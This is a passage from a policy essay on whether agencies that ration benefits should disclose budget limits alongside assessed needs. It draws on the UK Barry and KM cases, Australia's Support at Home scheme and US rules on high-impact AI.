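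Two parts of the definition leave room to avoid the rules. Systems that follow only human-written rules don't count as AI, but even a simple statistical model does. If one agency cut a person's hours using a regression and another made the same cut using a table that staff filled in by hand, only the first would have to carry out an assessment. The "principal basis" test also depends on how an agency describes its process. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to need the stricter scrutiny. A benefits agency could make the same argument about a score that a caseworker reviews, although under the memorandum human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category.

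### Assessed at X, funded at Y

These rules mostly concern the tool, so an agency that wants applicants to understand a budget limit has to do more than the law requires. It can state the assessed need and the funding separately, as in the letter that lists a need of 6,000 and a payment of 5,400. Support at Home already does something similar when it offers older Australians 60% of their assessed amount.

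Separate figures show an applicant where to complain, and the agency can also add them up. If 100 people are assessed at an average of 5,000 and each receives 10% less than their assessed amount, the agency can report a shortfall of 50,000 to the legislature. In *Barry*, Lord Clyde accepted that people might speak of unmet need, but held that, strictly, none exists once a council has met whatever its criteria treat as necessary. On that reasoning, hundreds of people in Gloucestershire could lose services without adding anything to the reported shortfall.

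Gloucestershire's experience is also the best evidence for the objection that candour leads to lawsuits. The council told Barry that it had run out of money, and a court ruled against it. It then reassessed people using stricter criteria, and the House of Lords approved that approach. A council lawyer would have concluded that it was safer to tighten the criteria in response to a shortage than to mention the shortage in a decision letter. An English council that now wrote "your eligible needs cost 6,000 and we can afford 5,400" would be admitting that it had broken the Care Act.

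A legislature could remove this risk by allowing agencies to pay less than the assessed amount if they disclose the reduction, as the Australian scheme does. Disability groups have reason to be wary, because openly reduced payments can become normal, and a right to have one's needs met is worth more than a right to know how far a payment falls short. The choice is easier in a capped programme, where nobody has a right to have their needs met, so applicants lose nothing when the agency explains its decision honestly.

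The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to withhold the formula than to withhold the limit. Someone who knows how many points each answer earns can distort her answers to fit, although the caseworkers who raised foster children's scores learned how to do so without a published formula. Knowing that a scheme has 50 places doesn't help anyone score higher. Last year's cut-off is more useful to someone who wants to cheat, because it shows how much exaggeration might be enough, but it changes with each round of applicants. An agency could publish the number of places and the budget in advance, publish the cut-off afterwards, and check the answers that matter most against other records.

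Front-line staff may also be blamed for a limit they did not set. An assessor who visits a woman at home and later tells her she will get 10% less is the only official she can be angry with. Cambridgeshire seems to have been trying to avoid such conflict. It thought the independent social worker's figure of £157,000 was plainly excessive but did not tell KM's family, and Lord Wilson accepted that a council has to keep a working relationship with the people it supports. The family came to believe KM was entitled to that much, and the case went through three courts. This is one dispute with a long history of mistrust, but in this case avoiding an unpleasant conversation did not spare staff the conflict.

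An agency can take some of the pressure off its assessors by sending the funding decision separately, under the name of whoever set the budget. People may disagree about whose name that should be. Gloucestershire blamed central government, which had changed how it shared out a grant and capped the council's power to raise local tax. Lord Lloyd agreed that the solution lay with ministers: "Having willed the end, Parliament must be asked to provide the means."
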